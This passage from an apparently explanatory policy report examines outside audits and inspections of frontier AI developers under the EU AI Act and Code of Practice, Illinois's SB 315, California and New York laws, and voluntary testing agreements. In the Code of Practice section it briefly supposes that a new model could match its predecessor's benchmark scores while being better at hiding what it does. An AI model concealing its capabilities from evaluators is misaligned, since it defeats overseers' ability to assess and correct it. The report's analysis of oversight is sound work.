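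A developer can object to an expert in writing but can't veto the appointment. In OpenAI's embedded assessments, by contrast, the company approves individual evaluators.

It isn't clear whether the Commission has used its power to evaluate a model. The regulation doesn't require it to announce an evaluation or publish the results, so outsiders might hear of one only if it led to a fine or somebody involved talked about it. The detailed rules were also only a few months old at the end of 2026.

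### Surprise inspections of AI products

One of these instruments does provide for unannounced inspection. In July 2026, legislators added *Article 75a* to the EU AI Act. It gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over certain AI systems, broadly products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. The article refers to a 2019 product safety regulation, which lists unannounced on-site inspections among those powers.

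Inspectors can enter the company's premises, examine and copy its records, question staff and record their answers. They can seal rooms and files during the inspection. If the company obstructs them, national authorities have to help, with the police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's permission first. The judge can check that the measures aren't arbitrary or excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary.

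The AI Office has to notify the national authority before an inspection. It has to tell the company the purpose and the possible fines "when conducting" the inspection, so the article doesn't require it to warn the company in advance. It can also use these powers before opening a formal investigation.

The 2019 regulation also lets authorities acquire samples of a product under a cover identity. For a chatbot, this could mean opening an account in an invented name. A company that gave known auditors a stricter filter wouldn't know which account was the inspector's.

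The AI Office can also order a company to keep data and documents. This would help investigators after an incident.

Inspectors can enter only premises in the European Union. Most leading developers have their headquarters and train their models in the United States, so inspectors visiting a Dublin office, for example, might find only sales staff. The article also allows remote inspections, which may be more useful because an inspector can look at a filter's settings from Brussels. But the inspections concern AI systems and their compliance with the Act, and don't give the AI Office a general right to search a developer for undisclosed models.

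### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The expectation that they use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, which saves them paperwork. Signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta was not on the list in April 2026. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it can try to prove its compliance another way.

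The safety chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), says that independent external evaluators should test a model in addition to the developer's own teams. There are two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process. Its scores on simple benchmarks must be no higher than the older model's, within a negligible margin, and there must be no known difference that would make it materially riskier.
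- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer initially decides whether either exception applies. A new model might score the same as its predecessor on simple benchmarks and still be better at hiding what it does. Under the Code, the developer is expected to justify the exception to the AI Office, so a regulator at least has a justification to check.

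Under the Code, evaluators should get "adequate" access, which can include activations, gradients and a helpful-only version "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and lists the three standards that Charnock and colleagues read as AL1 to AL3. This definition doesn't settle a disagreement between a developer and an evaluator about access to gradients. The Code is more specific about time, but its period of at least 20 business days is an example, not a strict minimum, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a simple test.

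Several provisions address curated evidence. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report that describes the versions of the model in use and the access it gave outside evaluators. The report must also state the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, much as Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do.

For each relevant evaluation, the developer must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Random selection makes it harder to show only the good transcripts, but five samples can easily miss a problem. If a broken tool spoiled one attempt in ten, all five samples would look normal 59% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more, and probably should when a result matters.

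After releasing a model, signatories to the Code should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. They have to publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators. A developer can't take legal action against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and those rules can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms give evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI's published contract clause gives its assessors. The limit on delays is in the Code's section on monitoring after release, so evaluators who test a model before release may not be able to rely on it.

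### Illinois, California and New York

Three American states have frontier AI laws, but only Illinois requires an independent audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework and hire a third party every year to check whether it complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks, reports and truthful statements.

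The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it isn't clear whether Accenture's business partnership with Anthropic would disqualify it from auditing the company.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for her work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but the audit provisions don't mention running the model, talking to employees or visiting without notice. She could argue that she needs to test the developer's filters to check a promise about them, but she would have to make that argument to the developer, which hired her.

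The developer can also require the auditor to read the material on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These rules protect secrets, but they make it much harder to compare documents. An auditor who reads a list of models on Monday and a computing budget on Thursday may not remember the list well enough to notice that a codename in the budget was missing from it.

The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If they ask for access to the report, they still get a redacted version, so the regulators who enforce the law normally see no more of the audit than the public does. The developer must keep the unredacted report, and describe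 and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, which suggests that its drafters expected officials to have them sometimes.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose much the same duties as Illinois's law, but neither requires annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both are disclosure laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework, report on new models and tell the state about serious incidents. New York, like Illinois, also makes large developers file a disclosure statement with the state, a form of registration. Regulators can use these laws to punish a company for a false statement, but neither law provides for an inspector to check whether the statement is true.

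Two California bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors, but neither would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer that chose to get a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain kinds of audit, and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. In the summer of 2026, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* still described the Illinois law as the first in the country to require audits of frontier developers.

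### Access by agreement

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire an outside auditor, which California and New York do not require. President Trump and representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that missed the end-of-December deadline would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, which could matter if it wants government contracts. The companies' September pledges on embedded evaluators were not binding either.

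AISI and CAISI also test models by agreement, without relying on a legal power to demand them. In 2024 CAISI, under an earlier name, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. AISI has written that it concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Even when it considers a model worth testing, the developer decides whether to provide it before release.

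These agreements have led developers to fix problems before release, and a developer that trusts a tester may share more than a law would require. But the institutes have the weakest access to developers that have something to hide and don't mind offending a government, and access to those developers would be the most valuable.

### Whether access should be compulsory

The main argument for making audits compulsory is that voluntary audits leave out the companies that most need them. Suppose there are ten developers and the two with the worst safeguards decline to be audited. The public then reads eight reassuring reports and may conclude that the industry is in good shape. A legal duty covers all ten developers and prevents them from ending an audit when the auditor asks about a missing log.

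A duty also protects companies that are open about their faults from losing customers to rivals that aren't. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law, and this protection may be one reason why. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators with more time and information are also less likely to overstate a model's dangers, which could benefit developers too.

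AISI notes that government testers can use national security information in their evaluations. A private auditor may be able to tell that a model gives detailed advice about a pathogen, but not whether the advice would help a group that an intelligence service is watching.

Security is the most serious objection. Any outside evaluator brings risks, and a regulator that evaluates several developers would be an especially attractive target for thieves. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) lists the risks of different kinds of access in a matrix, but notes that the list isn't exhaustive and that there may be risks nobody has publicly identified. The European rules require experts to maintain security protocols. The Commission could reduce the danger further by using structured access whenever a test doesn't require a copy of the weights.

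The objection about cost is weaker, at least for audits of the size Illinois lawmakers seem to have in mind. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lightest kind of audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The smallest company the Illinois law covers has revenue of $500 million, so the fee would be about 0.1% of its revenue. Staff time and delays could cost more than the fee. Levi and colleagues also warn of a patchwork of state laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states use the same basic template, so most of the work for one should count towards the others.

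Some critics accept outside assessment but want to limit it. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2504080025*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the Code should encourage it before release only if the model poses additional risks and the developer lacks its own expertise and can find qualified assessors. It also called for less emphasis on grey-box and white-box access. The condition about expertise misses much of the point of an audit. Anthropic has plenty of experts, but it was METR that objected when the company counted a missing survey answer as a no.

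Box-ticking is a particular danger in Illinois, because the auditor checks the company against a framework that the company wrote. A developer is more likely to pass if it promises to test its filters "periodically" than if it promises to test them every week. The Act limits this danger by listing ten subjects that a framework must cover, including the risks of internal use, and by making the company publish a justification for any material change to the framework. But the Act doesn't set a standard for how safe a model has to be.

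Gujarat's audits were compulsory but still unreliable while factories chose and paid the auditors. Companies in Illinois also choose and pay their auditors, and the state's audit provisions don't include random assignment, independent repeat checks or a limit on how long an auditor can stay with one client. Illinois could add repeat checks without changing who hires the auditor, for example by sending a second team to recheck a random fifth of the audits. But with only a handful of companies covered, that might mean one repeat a year.

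The last objection is that the Act concentrates power in the Commission, which can open an investigation, choose the experts, set the deadline and impose the fine. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market on preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Developers can challenge its decisions in the Court of Justice, but that can take years, and a model may be obsolete within months.

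A government that holds a helpful-only model could also be tempted to use it, for example to find weaknesses in another country's computers. Under Article 75a, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. A rule like that is easier to trust if someone outside the government can check that it is being followed.
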